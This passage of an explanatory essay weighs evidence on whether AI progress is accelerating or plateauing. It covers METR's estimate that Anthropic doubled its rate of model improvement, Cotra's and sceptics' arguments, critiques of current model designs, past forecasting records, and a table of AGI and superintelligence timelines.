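The most important assumption is that experiments, not researchers, limit progress, which Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge is contestable. It rules out AI systems speeding up progress by doing research. They also tried a version in which human labour counts, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, and found that halving the growth of compute would slow the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Under that version's constants, if compute had been growing fivefold a year before the slowdown, effective research labour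 would have to grow about eightfold a year to offset it. No company could hire that fast, but AI systems might be able to supply that much labour.

### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

The best public evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time at the company between 12 August and 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

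Their main published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The data included three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic had earlier estimated 1.7 without the newest of these models. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR widened its overall estimate to between 1.3 and 3 because it also considered other evidence that it wasn't sure how to interpret.

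METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, though other causes probably mattered a good deal when it began in late 2025. METR found no obstacle in compute, data or ideas that is likely to block progress in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the obstacles changed several times during the study.

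Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. His concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement for the most important claim, that AI caused the speed-up.

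Employees' estimates of their own productivity are poor evidence of how much AI speeds up a company. In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. If waiting for experiments takes up a quarter of a project's time, doing everything else 12 times as fast makes the whole project only 3.2 times as fast.

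METR's own attempts to measure productivity have run into other problems. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, technical workers typically said that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's staff, who knew how often people overestimate this, gave the lowest answers. A controlled trial would be better, but in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR calls its trial method unreliable because some developers refused to take part or withheld work they didn't want to do without AI. Newer models seem to speed developers up, whereas those of early 2025 had slowed experienced programmers down.

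METR researcher Kwa (2026) tried to infer the effect of coding agents from the amount of code merged at Anthropic. Staff there were merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Under several standard economic models, this implies that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. The estimate assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with him.

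### Why doubling progress takes so much help

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. She works at METR but took no part in the study. Her reasoning has three steps:

1. Progress comes partly from more compute and partly from better methods. If each contributes half and only methods speed up, they have to improve three times as fast, since ½ + ½ × 3 = 2. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
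2. Better methods require both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute for experiments grows no faster than before, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times.
3. Researchers who go faster also use up the easy ideas faster. After several months, they need even more help to keep up the same pace, so Cotra puts the present figure at perhaps ten times.

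She notes that this is close to the 12-fold figure from Anthropic's staff. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because METR has little trust in the polls and Cotra's figure would change a lot if experiments mattered more than labour.

Cotra then considers what happens if better models keep giving researchers more help. A simple extrapolation leads within a year to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. But her third step also shows how an acceleration could fade, because AI has to become more and more helpful just to keep progress at twice its old pace. If its contribution stopped growing, progress would gradually slow again, even though the models were still doing as much research as before. METR's data cover only about a year, too short to show which is happening.

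Sceptics have mostly questioned whether the pace doubled. Toby Ord points out that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-time jump. Allowing for that, he gets a speed-up of about 1.4 times, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. METR's finding about compute doesn't fully rule out his explanation, because compute could grow at its normal average rate but arrive in uneven steps, and a large step in the right year would make the line steeper.

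Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* had raised similar doubts when Mythos appeared. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests that it was about five times as large. Anthropic had also been trailing on Epoch AI's index, so it may simply have caught up. METR's figure falls to 1.4 when it includes models from every developer, which is consistent with Anthropic catching up, but also with Anthropic tuning its models to benchmarks less than its rivals did.

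Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies to Ord that benchmark scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the main one it could publish. That may be true, but the unpublished reasons can't persuade anyone who hasn't seen them. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, checked public data expecting to cast doubt on the result and ended up convinced. The more lasting objection is that the index consists mostly of tasks whose answers are easy to check, so progress on untidy work may not have sped up as much. METR lists this among the reasons the estimate could be too high, but it also notes that the index has sometimes understated progress. For example, scores on mathematics tests have not accelerated much, although models have begun to solve famous open problems.

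Even the lower figure, 1.4, would be an acceleration. Anyone predicting a plateau from this evidence would have to argue that AI's help will soon stop growing or that a new bottleneck will appear.

### Is something missing from today's models?

Some researchers expect a plateau because they think the current design lacks something essential. LeCun, for example, doubts that scaling up language models will be enough to reach human-level intelligence. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, describes 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and the present as "the age of research again, just with big computers". The publication Transformer, which quotes both, says there is little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working.

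The most concrete version of the argument is that models need far more experience than people do to learn a skill. The Transformer journalist learned to drive after about 50 supervised hours. Waymo's system has drawn on 200 million real miles, which at 30 miles an hour is nearly 7 million hours, or about 130,000 times as much. Language models also stop learning when training ends, because their parameters no longer change, whereas a person who makes a mistake at work on Monday can usually avoid it on Tuesday.

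These weaknesses don't by themselves limit what a model can eventually do, because a company needs to gather the experience only once and every copy of the model can then use it. Inefficient learning matters most where experience is scarce or expensive, as in a new business or a rare disease. It is therefore a better reason to expect uneven progress than to expect all progress to stop.

Marcus argues instead that recent gains have come largely from adding symbolic tools, such as programs that run and check code, and that these tools work best in fields like mathematics and software. On this view, progress will slow once developers have made full use of them. He also predicted that Mythos would complete fewer than 20%, and perhaps fewer than 10%, of the jobs in the Remote Labor Index, a test made up of paid online work.

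He may be right about the tools. But if a language model with a code interpreter counts as a hybrid system, we can't infer much about the products companies sell from the limits of pure language models. Developers can keep adding whatever is missing, as they did with reasoning and tools. Sutskever's remark is consistent with this, since he expects research to find new methods that developers can then run on large computers. Anyone who forecasts a plateau from the design of today's models has to assume that developers won't find a good enough substitute for the missing part. None of these arguments gives a date or a level of ability at which progress should stop.

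### How earlier forecasts turned out

Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022. He argued that larger models would not fix problems such as unreliable facts and weak reasoning, and that scaling might already be near diminishing returns. A year later, OpenAI released GPT-4, which was largely the product of a much bigger training run and was far more capable than GPT-3.5. Marcus now says the essay was about the limits of pure scaling. He has a better case on that reading, because models still make up facts and much of the progress since GPT-4 has come from reinforcement learning and tools.

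In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic, and Sutskever told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. The reports were right about Orion, which underwhelmed users when OpenAI released it as GPT-4.5 three months later. But AI as a whole was not levelling off. In December, weeks after the reports, OpenAI had already previewed o3, a reasoning model that did far better on mathematics and code.

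Much the same happened with GPT-5 in August 2025. Many commentators had expected a leap like the one to GPT-4 and took the smaller improvement as a sign of a plateau. METR measured GPT-5's time horizon at about three and a half hours. Seven months later, it measured Mythos Preview's at 16 hours or more, at least four times as long. GPT-5's smaller training run also made it a poor test of what scaling could do.

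Other forecasts have overestimated the pace of progress. In March 2025, Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By Anthropic's own count, Claude wrote just over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, fourteen months later, and Anthropic is probably among the heaviest users of AI. Also in March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027, which would match or exceed the abilities of Nobel laureates in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* set out what this would mean and gave reasons for doubting it. The deadline has not quite passed, but METR found in October that Claude still worked mainly as an assistant to Anthropic's researchers.

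Careful forecasters have also underestimated the pace of progress. At the original seven-month doubling time, the longest time horizon would have grown from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes to about three and a half hours by March 2026, less than a quarter of what METR then measured. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's team had not expected much acceleration either, according to Zvi Mowshowitz.

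Forecasters who wrongly predicted a plateau were right that one source of improvement had weakened, but they assumed that no other would take its place. Those who expected faster progress than occurred usually took success at well-defined tasks as a sign that AI would soon handle whole jobs.

### Current forecasts

The AI Futures Project uses one of the faster trends. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) estimates that METR's time horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, had AI doubling the pace of research in early 2027, so METR's finding puts Anthropic a few months ahead of that schedule. Greenblatt now says the METR study greatly raises the probability of superintelligence within one to two years.

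In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his essays on AI and compute, Ord says he expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, uses a demanding definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) requires AGI to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

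| Forecaster | What they are forecasting | When |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | AI that matches or exceeds Nobel laureates in most disciplines | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Cotra, November 2026 | Superintelligence, if the acceleration compounds | Within a year |
| Shlegeris, late 2026 | Superintelligence | About a one in three chance within a year |
| AI Futures, April 2026 | Half of month-long software tasks (calculated here from its doubling time and a 16-hour start) | Mid-2027 |
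| METR, March 2025 | Half of month-long software tasks, by extending its trend | Late 2028 to early 2031 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, November 2025 | Half of month-long software tasks, if compute slows from about 2028 | 2033 |
| Ord, 2026 | Appreciably slower progress | From 2027 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI as defined above, if it arrives before 2100 | Median 2047 |
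| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | Median 2050 |

Much of the spread in forecasts comes from how they define the milestone. A model could complete half of all month-long software tasks and still do worse than a good lawyer or teacher, so it would not count as AGI under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition. Someone could therefore accept both mid-2027 for the software tasks and the 2040s for AGI without expecting a plateau in between.

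The forecasters also had different evidence. The institute surveyed its panel in April and May, before Astra's release and METR's study, and has since said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Cotra, Greenblatt and Shlegeris responded to METR's study within weeks of its publication, and most of the evidence behind the study is still secret.
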